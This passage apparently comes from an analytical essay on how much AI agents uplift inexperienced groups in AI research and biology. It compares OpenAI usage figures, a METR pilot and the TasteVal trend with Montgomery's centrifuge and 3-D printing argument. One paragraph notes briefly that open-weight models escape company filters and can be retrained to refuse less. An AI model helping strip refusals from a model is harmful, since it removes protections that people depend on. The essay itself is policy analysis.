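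An agent at OpenAI works with tested code, good records of earlier runs and instructions from experienced researchers, who can also catch many of its mistakes. If an agent fails at a fifth of its monitoring tasks, an expert team may notice the faults it missed, while a beginner may lose weeks of computation to one of them. The biology novices had a similar problem when they could not tell that a model had recommended the wrong materials. OpenAI's figures therefore probably overstate what an inexperienced group could do with the same agents.

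Outsiders may also be unable to afford as much help. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026. At that rate, a team of ten working 250 days a year would spend $6 million annually. But the low cost of the TasteVal attempts shows that a team can benefit from agents without using them so heavily.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, suggests that denying a group the strongest AI models would slow its work rather than stop it. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adjusts an AI model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the weaker Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the better model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment tested only a single well-defined task.

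The TasteVal trend gives another rough estimate. If the multiplier doubles every three months, then when the leading model has a multiplier of 2.3, a model four months behind would have about 0.9 and a model eight months behind about 0.4. A group using the model eight months behind would need more than twice as much chip time as the best expert, but would match that expert about four months later if the trend continued. Such trends may not last, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

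Safeguards would probably hinder a group more in biology than in AI development. The laboratory trial used models without safety filters, so an ordinary customer asking similar questions might get less help. Refusals can affect AI research too, and in TasteVal both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight problems. But most of the work of training a model looks the same whatever the model is for, so a company can block questions about dangerous viruses more easily than questions about why a training run has slowed down. A company's filters also don't apply to people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and those people can retrain the model to refuse less.

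None of these experiments had beginners train a large model. A useful trial would randomly assign inexperienced teams to work with or without AI agents on a training run with known faults, such as badly shuffled data. The number of faults each team found and the amount of computation it wasted would measure the missing skill much more directly.

### Comparing AI with 3-D printing

Montgomery thinks AI, like 3-D printing, will meet the same barriers to adoption as centrifuges did. He expects both to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because other governments would still find and resist secret programs. For example, a hall of 3-D printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one of ordinary centrifuges, so it would be no easier to hide from heat-detecting satellites.

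Montgomery says much less about AI as a source of skill. He mentions that it could speed up the design of prototype centrifuge parts, but mostly discusses AI as a way to find secret nuclear sites. Early attempts at this had mixed results, and one system that searched news articles missed known cases.

The laboratory trial largely supports his view of the barriers. Access to some of the best models of the time hardly changed how many novices finished. An AI adviser in a centrifuge workshop would have similar limits. It might have told Iraq's engineers early on that their machine was out of balance, but they would still have had to buy a balancing machine and make better parts.

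The results from AI research are harder to reconcile with Montgomery's argument. A buyer of a 3-D printer has to learn how to operate it, but an AI agent can do part of a developer's work without the developer learning how. Manufacturers similarly built the technician's skill at PCR into a machine. TasteVal suggests that AI has started to supply skill in choosing experiments, at least on small problems with clear scores. Some of Montgomery's barriers would remain even if agents supplied all the technical skill, because users would still need chips and leaders could still set impossible deadlines.

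His conclusion about the net effect could also still be right, because the experiments measure how much AI helps its users, not how well governments and companies would respond.
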